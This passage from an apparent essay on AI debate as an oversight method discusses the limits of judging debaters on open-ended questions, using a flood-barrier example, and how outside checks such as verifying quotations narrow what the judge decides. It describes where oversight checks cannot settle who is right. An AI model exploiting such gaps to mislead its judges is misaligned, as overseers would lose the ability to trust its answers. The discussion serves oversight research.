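The debate experiments avoided this feedback because they used fixed sets of problems. A developer who let models invent their own debate questions would have to deal with it, and on open-ended subjects there may be no program that can distinguish well-posed questions from hopeless ones.

### What remains for the judge

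Suppose two models debate whether a city should build a flood barrier. There is no answer key and may never be one, because nobody will see what would have happened under the other decision. A program could check the cost figures against the city's accounts, but it couldn't decide how to weigh a guaranteed expense against a rare disaster. A game like SpyRL could reward a report that shows a full grasp of the documents, but such a report can still recommend the wrong decision. People most want debate for questions like this, which seldom come with labels, checks or rules that settle who is right.

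Outside checks can still reduce what the judge has to decide. In the reading experiments, for example, a program verified the debaters' quotations, and the judge decided which of the genuine ones answered the question.
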